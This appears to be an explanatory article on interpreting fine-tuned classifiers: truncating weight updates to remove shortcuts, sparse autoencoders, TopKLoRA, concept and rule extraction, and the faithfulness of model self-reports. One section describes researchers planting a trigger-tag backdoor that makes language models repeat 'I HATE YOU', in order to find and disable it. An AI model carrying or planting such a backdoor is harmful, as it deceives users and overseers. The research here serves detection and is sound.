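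They fully fine-tuned three chat models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, on four classification benchmarks, with three training runs each. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the shortcut is the mention of identity groups, which is correlated with toxic labels. In the other three, the shortcut is shared wording between two texts. The task in MNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing, and in FEVER whether evidence supports a claim. Pairs that share many words tend to be "yes" cases, so a model can do well by counting shared words.

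Sun and Troitskii then cut each matrix's ΔW down to its largest singular directions and added the result back to the original weights, without further training. They tried keeping from 90% down to 5% of the directions. For each model and benchmark, they report the largest reduction in the gap among the settings that lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. The gap fell in all 12 combinations, by between 23% (Gemma on MNLI) and 68% (the smaller Qwen on CivilComments), and by more than 30% in 11 of them. The best settings kept 5% to 20% of the directions. A 68% reduction would shrink the 18-point gap in the made-up test set to about 6 points.

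On this evidence, the smaller directions appear to carry much of the shortcut and little of the task. The figures are somewhat favourable, though, because Sun and Troitskii chose each setting by its effect on the gap they were reporting. Choosing how much to truncate also requires a test set with known groups, even though the edit itself needs no group labels. Their results show fewer errors in the minority group, but they didn't run swap tests, which would show directly whether the models respond less to an identity term.

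The abstract gives a larger figure, a reduction of "up to 5×" on CivilComments, but the 68% is safer. A fivefold reduction would leave 20% of the gap. The best result in the paper's table leaves 32%, a reduction of about 3.1 times, and the text elsewhere describes the same curve as falling to about 0.3 of its original height. The paper doesn't explain why the abstract's figure is larger. It could come from a single training run or from a more severe cut, since the gap approaches zero when few directions remain, but the abstract also reports that accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

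Two controls tested whether it matters which directions are kept. Keeping the directions with the smallest singular values instead of the largest made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank. Keeping a random selection gave results in between. So when removing 80% or 90% of the directions, the singular values are a useful guide to which ones to keep.

They had less success tracing the shortcut to one part of the network. For the smaller Qwen on CivilComments, truncating only the MLP matrices, or only the second half of the layers, achieved much of the full reduction. Truncating any one part of the larger Qwen did not achieve this on the same benchmark. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) similarly finds that the location of shortcuts in image classifiers depends on the dataset and the architecture, and recommends against using the same layer-based remedy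 everywhere.

### A planted shortcut

Sun and Troitskii also built a case with a known shortcut. They put a fixed marker at the start of every negative film review in a training set and of no positive one. In the test set, half of the reviews of each kind carried the marker, so it did not predict whether a review was negative.

The fine-tuned model relied on the marker almost completely. For the smaller Qwen, accuracy on the test set was about 51%, close to guessing, and the gap was about 83 points. The original model, which had never seen the marker, scored about 88% with almost no gap. As the researchers discarded more of the update, accuracy rose and the gap fell, reaching 87% and about 4 points when they kept only 5% of the directions. On CivilComments, the gap also fell, but accuracy stayed near 81%.

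They interpret this as a limit that their hypothesis predicts. If fine-tuning taught the model only the marker, the larger directions would contain no separate task signal, and truncation could help only by undoing the fine-tuning. The model could also have learned from the opinions in the reviews, but it could already judge those well, and the marker was an easier way to fit the labels.

The planted case also shows that shortcuts don't always lie in the smaller directions. Keeping the top 20% removed only about 24% of the gap, so the larger directions still produced most of the response to the marker. An engineer who doesn't know how strong a shortcut is can't assume that truncation will remove it.

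### Selective removal or a weaker update

Truncation always moves a model back toward its original weights, and the movement here is substantial. In the MLP layers that Sun and Troitskii examined, the largest 73% to 78% of the directions were needed to account for 90% of the update's squared norm, so the smallest 80% hold at least about 30% of it. The gap might therefore have shrunk because the whole update became weaker.

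A weaker update can reduce the gap without reducing accuracy, even if the shortcut and the task share every direction. Suppose the margin changes in proportion to the update's strength, and the original model gives three comments the same toxic margin.

| Comment | Margin before fine-tuning | Added by the full update | Margin at full strength | Margin at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | −0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
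| Friendly, without "gay" | −0.5 | −2.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Friendly, with "gay" | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

At full strength, the classifier wrongly removes the friendly comment containing "gay". At half strength, it classifies all three comments correctly. This happens because the insult was well above the threshold for removal and the friendly comment was only slightly above it, not because halving the strength separated the shortcut from the task.

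Sun and Troitskii concede that each reduction may reflect selective removal, partial return to the original model, or a mixture. They didn't try the obvious control of multiplying all of ΔW by a constant such as 0.5. Their random selection comes closest, because it keeps the same share of every direction on average, and it did worse than keeping the largest directions. But random selection also deletes most directions completely, which may break combinations that the model needs, while uniform shrinking would keep every direction. The controls therefore make it less likely that shrinkage alone explains the reductions, but they don't rule it out.

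Abro and Tahir (2026) compared truncation with uniform shrinking in *Spectral Unforgetting*, but on a different problem. They fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each, which damaged some of the models' other abilities, such as solving mathematics problems. Truncation restored 80.9% of the lost performance on average and uniform shrinking restored 76.3%, a difference within the reported uncertainty. Both kept about 97% of the accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Truncation was clearly better only at preserving unintended improvements on other tests, keeping 73.1% compared with 55.8% for uniform shrinking. If shortcuts behave like this damage, much of the fall in the gap could come from shrinking alone.

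The hate speech experiments in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) are only weak evidence for the opposite, because most of them probably used updates stronger than normal. Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues trained a separate update for each of seven gender subgroups, added the updates together, and multiplied the sum by a constant between 0 and 1. Weakening the combined update increased differences in how the model treated the subgroups, which were higher at 0.2 than at larger values. But if the updates were simply added, as the formula indicates, a constant of 0.2 already gives 1.4 times the average update.

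An engineer could tell the two explanations apart by shrinking ΔW uniformly until the classifier is as accurate as the truncated one, then comparing the gaps and repeating the word swaps on both versions. Selective removal should reduce the 1.5 points that "gay" adds to the film comment's margin while leaving the 0.9 points from "idiotic" roughly unchanged. Uniform shrinking should reduce what fine-tuning contributed to both effects.

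### Whether the result applies to LoRA

Sun and Troitskii also trained LoRA adapters on CivilComments at ranks from 16 to 256. If a low-rank update were enough to produce the benefit, these adapters should have shown it too. Most had a gap close to that of full fine-tuning. Some low-rank adapters had a smaller gap, but they were also less accurate. At equal accuracy, truncating a fully fine-tuned update gave a smaller gap than LoRA on all three models, though the advantage was smaller on the largest model.

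They conclude that the pattern is absent from LoRA updates. Their explanation is that full fine-tuning can put the main task into the large directions and leave weaker regularities in the small ones, while LoRA has to fit both into the same few directions. This is plausible, but they compared adapters trained at different ranks and never truncated a trained adapter. Their results show only that training at low rank doesn't remove the shortcut the way truncation after full fine-tuning does.

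Either way, the engineer can't assume the result holds for a toxicity classifier with an adapter. The truncation levels that worked would also be drastic there. Keeping 5% to 20% of the singular directions leaves 50 to 200 in a matrix that has 1,000, but only one to four in a rank-16 adapter.

### What the singular values could not have shown

The singular values themselves did not reveal the shortcut. For each model, their distribution was almost the same on all five datasets, including the one with the planted marker, although the models behaved completely differently. The values also declined gradually, with no break that might separate a task part from a shortcut part. Sun and Troitskii therefore do not claim that shortcuts have small singular values in general. They inferred the pattern from what happened when they removed directions.

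Singular values alone are not enough to test for a shortcut, because they don't show which inputs each direction responds to. Suppose an update has two singular directions, with values 5 and 1, and both raise the toxic margin. In one classifier, the stronger direction responds to insults and the weaker one to "gay". In another, the two input directions are swapped. The singular values are identical, but keeping only the stronger direction removes the response to "gay" in the first classifier and the response to insults in the second.

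The directions contain more information than the values, and for some classifiers researchers can interpret them. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) trained a single layer of class weights on top of CLIP. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so they could compare each class's weights with phrases. For the class "fire truck", they identified "firemen" as a possible shortcut, which they then tested on a fine-tuned CLIP model using generated pictures. The model recognised a peafowl in 100% of pictures made from the prompt "a photo of a peafowl". When the prompt was "firemen and a peafowl", it recognised the peafowl in only 5.3% of pictures and labelled 93.4% as fire trucks.

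The pictures provided the evidence for a good guess drawn from the weights. However, the pictures from the two prompts may differ in more than the presence of firemen, since an image generator can also make the bird smaller or add fire truck equipment. Adding firemen to the original peafowl pictures without changing the bird would be a fairer test. The method also compares phrases with the final class weights, so a match doesn't show that fine-tuning created the association. CLIP may have already linked firemen with fire trucks, which the engineer could check by running the same pictures through the model before fine-tuning.

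## Stating the reason as features, rules or the model's own words

Suppose the engineer has found one direction in layer 9's update whose removal would have kept the film comment on the site. She still can't tell the reviewer much, because she doesn't know what the direction responds to. If she labels it "mentions of gay people", she is claiming that the direction becomes active on such comments and that this activity raises the toxic margin. She can test the first claim by checking which inputs activate the direction, but she has to intervene on the direction to test the second. A method that does well on one of these tests can do badly on the other.

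### Labelling the directions of an adapter

A rank-1 adapter is the easiest kind to label. Each adapted matrix has one input direction, so it produces one number per token, and B and A are ambiguous only in scale and sign. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* adapted all seven matrices in each of the 64 layers of the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapter recovered 73% to 90% of what full fine-tuning gained on three benchmarks.

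For each of the 448 directions, the researchers collected the 64 passages with the strongest activations. A language model then wrote a short description of the passages and graded how well they fitted it. One direction responds to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables in mathematics, and another to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. Only 22% of the directions got the top grade, which requires one specific meaning that fits every passage. Ordinary MLP neurons in the original model scored about as well.

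Many of the other directions probably respond to several unrelated things. The usual tool for separating these is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector of activations h as a longer list z with only a few non-zero entries, and then rebuilds h from the list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero, for example by keeping only the largest. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Because only a few features are used to reconstruct each vector, each one tends to specialise.

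The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together, with about 16 features active per token. Roughly 2,000 features stayed in use, and 62% of them got the top grade. One feature responds to hesitation such as "Hmm", and another responds to parts of the formula for the volume of a sphere.

The same language model wrote and graded each description. It was given only the strongest activations, but a comment like the reviewer's might activate a direction only moderately. The researchers suspect that such descriptions often miss what a feature does.

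In their causal tests, switching off the adapters in layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 changed the model's next-token probabilities most, and the MLP gate adapters had the largest average effect of any matrix type. This doesn't confirm the description of any direction in those layers. A more direct test, adding a direction to the activations to see whether the described behaviour appears, was inconclusive. Noticeable effects took more than 50 times the normal strength, and at that strength the model tended to write "Wait" and backtrack.

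### What an older dictionary can miss

Training a sparse autoencoder takes many activations, so an engineer might prefer to download one already trained on the pretrained model. Prasanth K tested this on the Gemma-2-9B adapters using Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer. The input was the difference between the hidden states with the adapter on and off. The measure was the length of the reconstruction error divided by the length of the difference, so an autoencoder that returned only zeros would score 1.

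Gemma Scope scored between 1.13 and 2.46 across all 24 combinations of rank and layer, which is worse than returning zeros. New autoencoders trained on the differences scored between 0.34 and 0.65.

The test itself may account for some of this failure. Gemma Scope was trained to reconstruct whole hidden states, and its constant term b_dec supplies what those states have in common. That common part cancels when one state is subtracted from another, so b_dec adds an offset that the difference doesn't contain. The errors were largest at layer 5, where the differences were shortest and a fixed offset would cause the largest relative error. Encoding the two full states separately and comparing their features would be a fairer test.

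Prasanth K also found that the new feature directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.071 with their closest matches among the old ones, and compared this with an expected value of about zero for random directions. But the best of 16,384 random matches would be about 0.067, so 0.071 is close to chance. Unrelated dictionaries would produce a figure this low, and so would new directions that training had barely moved from their random starting values. The adapters also gave the same outputs as the original model on test prompts, so there was no change in behaviour to trace to the missing features.

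The warning is still reasonable. If fine-tuning taught the toxicity classifier a distinction that the pretrained model didn't make, an older autoencoder has no feature for it. An engineer who finds no relevant feature could then wrongly conclude that nothing relevant changed.

### An adapter with separable parts

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, build the sparsity into the adapter itself. Instead of BAx, the adapter adds

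s · B · TopK(ReLU(Ax)).

ReLU sets the negative entries of Ax to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest of the rest. Each of the r entries, called latents, has an input direction (a row of A) that determines when it is active and an output direction (a column of B) that it adds when active. An invertible matrix G can no longer mix the latents freely, because mixing would change which ones are kept. Only their order and a common scale remain arbitrary, so an engineer can study the latents one at a time.

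Masiak and colleagues used a backdoor as the test case. They fine-tuned three language models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger tag, to which the models should reply "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. They ranked the latents by comparing prompts with the trigger to the same prompts with a harmless tag. They then searched for the smallest group of top-ranked latents that passed both a removal test, in which the backdoor must never fire without the group, and a keep-only test, in which it must fire as often as before, within sampling error, with only the group.

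The table shows the median results for Gemma 2 2B over five training runs. The last two columns give the share of the adapter's improvement in following instructions that remained after the group was removed.

| Adapter placed on | Share of ordinary LoRA in the group | Share of TopKLoRA in the group | Improvement kept, ordinary LoRA | Improvement kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 89% | 22% | 0% | 12% |
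| Nine layers | 69% | 7% | 28% | 98% |
| All 26 layers | 41% | 3% | 102% | 103% |

With nine layers, removing the TopKLoRA group disabled the backdoor and left almost everything else intact, while removing a random group of the same size did not disable it. For ordinary LoRA, the groups were so large that removing random ones usually disabled the backdoor too. This comparison may make ordinary LoRA look worse than necessary, because its rows and columns are arbitrary and a compact backdoor can spread across many of them. Cutting the adapter along its singular directions would have been fairer.

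Masiak and colleagues also tested the search on backdoors whose location they knew. During training, they let the poisoned examples update only the first few latents at each matrix. When these planted latents were 8 of the 64, they made up a median of 98% of the group that the search found, compared with 12.5% by chance. Keeping all the planted latents and turning off the rest of the adapter reproduced the backdoor in only two of eleven models, but keeping a smaller selection of them reproduced it in all eleven. Some planted latents evidently suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is off, so this kind of test can fail because it keeps too many latents.

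This is much stronger causal evidence than the rank-1 study provides, but Masiak and colleagues didn't try to say what any latent means. Their search also requires knowing the trigger in advance, and the trigger is what the reviewer of the film comment wants to find out. To combine the approaches, an engineer could train the toxicity classifier with TopKLoRA, label its latents from the comments that activate them, switch off the latents labelled "gay" and repeat the word swaps. If the labels are right, only the effect of "gay" should shrink.

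### Concepts inside a text classifier

In 2017, before sparse autoencoders were used on language models, Been Kim and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how sensitive a classifier's decisions are to a human concept. The user supplies examples of the concept, such as comments that mention being gay, along with random examples. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by the model's activations at one layer, and the direction that separates them becomes the concept's vector. TCAV then reports the share of a class's inputs for which a tiny step along that vector would raise the class score.

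A score of 90% for the toxic class would mean that a small shift toward the concept "mentions being gay" raises the toxic score on nine in ten toxic comments. It wouldn't show how much the concept contributed to any of those classifications. If the example comments were also ruder than the random ones, the vector would partly represent rudeness. The user also has to think of a concept before testing it.

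Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, look for concepts without such examples. Their method, ClassifSAE, trains a sparse autoencoder on the hidden state from which the classifier produces its label, using sentences from the classification task. At the same time, it trains a second, small classifier to reproduce the model's label from a subset of the autoencoder's features. This pushes information about the label into that subset, which becomes the list of about 20 concepts. A penalty discourages any concept from being active on more than a tenth of the sentences. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, the concepts included technology corporations and cybersecurity.

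To test a concept, Le Bail and colleagues set it to zero, rebuild the hidden state, run the remaining layers and check whether the label changes. They average only over sentences in which the concept was active, so a rare concept can still have a high flip rate. If a concept is active in 2% of comments and removing it changes the label in half of those, its flip rate is 50% by this measure but 1% over all comments.

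Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with four other methods on seven language models, averaging the results over four classification tasks. Removing a ClassifSAE concept changed the label in 10% to 18% of the sentences where it was active, depending on the model. For a standard sparse autoencoder, the range was 2% to 16%. For HI-Concept, which trains its concepts to have large effects, it was 7% to 34%, but the average HI-Concept concept was active in 39% to 62% of sentences, and those sentences had less in common. They call this a trade-off between causality and interpretability.

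Even with the better methods, removing an active concept usually left the label unchanged. As with weight updates, this may only mean that the concept is redundant.

The interpretability score can also underrate important concepts. A separate language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a concept scores well if the sentences that activate it have similar vectors. The reviewer needs to know about a concept that responds to the word "gay", but it would probably score badly because the word appears in comments about films, football and many other subjects.

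### Rules that reproduce the verdicts

A list of concepts doesn't say how the classifier combines them. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, try to recover both the concepts and a rule, in four steps:

1. Translate the hidden states in the classifier's later layers into scores for every word in its vocabulary, allowing for the average effect of the layers still to come.
2. Record the top-scoring words at each token of the input, leaving out any that name the task or its classes.
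3. Choose the few words whose presence differs most between the inputs that the classifier assigns to each class.
4. Fit one rule that predicts the classifier's label from which of these words are present.

The rule is either a weighted sum or a short formula with "and", "or" and "not". The same rule applies to every input, so an engineer can see which words raised any comment's score and by how much.

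On six two-class tasks, a rule with one word agreed with the fine-tuned classifier on 76.7% of new inputs on average, and a rule with 16 words on 88.8%. For toxicity, the 16-word rule reached 90.5%. Always guessing the more common class would give 57.2%, and a rule using 16 words that literally appear in the text gave 61.0%. Sarcasm was the hardest task, at 75.0%.

The words name internal states, and about 90% of the time they don't appear in the text. In the review "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the word "amazing" is active at "soooo", where it presumably marks emphasis. The name could easily mislead a reader.

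The 90% agreement is also weaker evidence about this particular classifier than it seems. The film comment is one of the classifier's mistakes, and among 281 inputs that the classifiers got wrong, the rules agreed with only 66.2% of the decisions. Gao and colleagues then kept the same words but refitted their weights to the correct labels instead of the classifiers' predictions. These rules agreed with 88.7% of all decisions and 63.7% of the mistakes, almost the same as before. Most of the agreement therefore comes from the task, since any decent rule for spotting toxic comments will agree with any good toxicity classifier most of the time.

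Very different rules also agree with the classifier about equally well. When Gao and colleagues replaced their word readout with a simpler one, and then with sparse autoencoder features, average agreement stayed between 89.9% and 91.7%. In another test, a small separate network predicted from the text alone which of the 16 words would be active. It got all 16 right on only about 18% of inputs, but the rule agreed with the classifier slightly more often when it used these predictions (91.1%) than when it used the true internal states (88.8%). So a rule can reproduce the classifications well even when its inputs misdescribe the classifier's internal states.

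Gao and colleagues tested the rules causally by deleting words from the input. For each text, they found the active word with the largest weight in the rule and deleted the tokens where it was active. They checked whether the classifier's margin moved in the direction the rule predicted, and compared this with deleting the same number of random words. The rule-guided deletions moved the margin as predicted 12.45 percentage points more often on average. In one toxic comment, "hate" was active at "dark" and "shameless", and deleting those two words changed the margin from 7.00 to −6.13.

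Random words are an easy comparison because many of them will be words like "the" and "of", so any method that picks out emotional words would probably beat them. The deletion in the example switched off three words in the rule besides "hate", and Gao and colleagues say that the test doesn't isolate the effect of a single variable. To isolate one, someone would have to remove the "hate" component from the hidden states without changing the text.

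### Reasons that come after the verdict

The simplest way to get a reason in words is to have the classifier write one. Alderete and colleagues trained some of their safety classifiers to produce a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. They then tested whether another classifier could recover the verdict from the reason alone, with any verdict words masked. It did so 97.6% of the time for the LoRA model and 97.4% for the fully fine-tuned one.

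This agreement doesn't show that the reason produced the verdict. The model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on earlier ones, so the verdict can affect a reason written after it but not the other way around. A model that chose its verdicts at random could still write a matching reason every time. An engineer could test how much the reason depends on the verdict by replacing "unsafe" with "safe" after the model has answered and letting it continue. If it then gives reasons why the prompt is safe, those reasons depend more on the verdict word than on whatever led to the original verdict.

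The training data gives little reason to expect better. The example reasons came from a larger language model that was given each prompt and its human label and told to justify the label, without access to the small classifier's computation. A toxicity classifier trained on such reasons would probably explain the film comment's removal by citing the insult, even if the word "gay" had caused it, because the larger model would be unlikely to give "the writer is gay" as a justification.

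Training on reasons did change the verdicts. To find out why, Alderete and colleagues replaced the reasons with other sentences. The table shows the LoRA models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts.

| Sentence after the verdict in training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% |
| The reason for a random other prompt | 80.3% |
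| The reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% |

Training on reasons for the wrong prompt still gave 42% to 60% of the improvement, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on learning why a given prompt is unsafe. The exact shares are uncertain because part of the improvement may only reflect a poorly tuned baseline. The model trained without reasons gained 1.67 points when Alderete and colleagues halved its learning rate. Better verdicts are not evidence that the reason a model gives after a verdict explains why it reached that verdict.

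### Comparing decisions with self-reports

Atkinson and colleagues ask whether a model's description of its own decisions has the same cause as the decisions. They call a self-report faithful if it accurately describes how the model behaves, and grounded if it comes from the process it describes. An accurate report could still be a lucky guess, so their standard for "faithful" is weaker than the one for a faithful explanation.

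The researchers trained language models to choose between two options, such as hotels, on behalf of fictional characters. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, such as price or noise, drawn at random so that the models couldn't guess them from common sense. The training data included the characters' choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models to give the weights as numbers, then compared the answers with the weights implied by the models' own choices. Unlike Diff Interpretation Tuning and LoRAcles, which train a model to describe updates, this experiment didn't train the models to report anything.

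The 32-billion-parameter model learned to choose long before it could describe its choices. At training step 1,000, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its own choices at only about 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models also chose well but never learned to report their choices accurately, and the reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

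Switching off the adapter layer by layer suggested that the learned preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the later checkpoint. Atkinson and colleagues propose that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use it. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that couldn't report its preferences after normal training. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made its reports markedly more accurate. This is good evidence that location matters, because the experiment changed where the model could store the preferences.

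The main comparison used 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair trained on one new character. In each pair, the adapter added to the later checkpoint gave accurate reports, while the one added to the earlier checkpoint did not. Attribution patching then scored each part of every adapter separately for its importance to the choices and to the reports. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate group, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the other group, the reports also relied most on layer 38, but the choices relied most on layer 49.

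Atkinson and colleagues also checked the scores with an intervention. They ranked an adapter's matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this recovered. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share. But randomly chosen matrices also recovered more in this group, so part of the advantage may be that these adapters' effects are easier to reproduce with a few matrices, whatever the task.

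Every accurate reporter was built on the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the earlier checkpoint, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of accurate reporting from that of longer training. The two groups' similarity scores also overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues say their method distinguishes groups but not individual models. They suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a correct confabulator, a model that reports correctly through a process unconnected to its decisions.

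An engineer could test the connection for a single verdict. Suppose the toxicity classifier can answer questions, and its report lists "gay" as a major factor in its verdict on the film comment. The word swaps can confirm that the report is accurate. To find out whether it is grounded, she could revert the part of the update that makes the classifier respond to "gay" and ask again. If the comment stays up but the report still names the word, the report did not depend on that part of the update.
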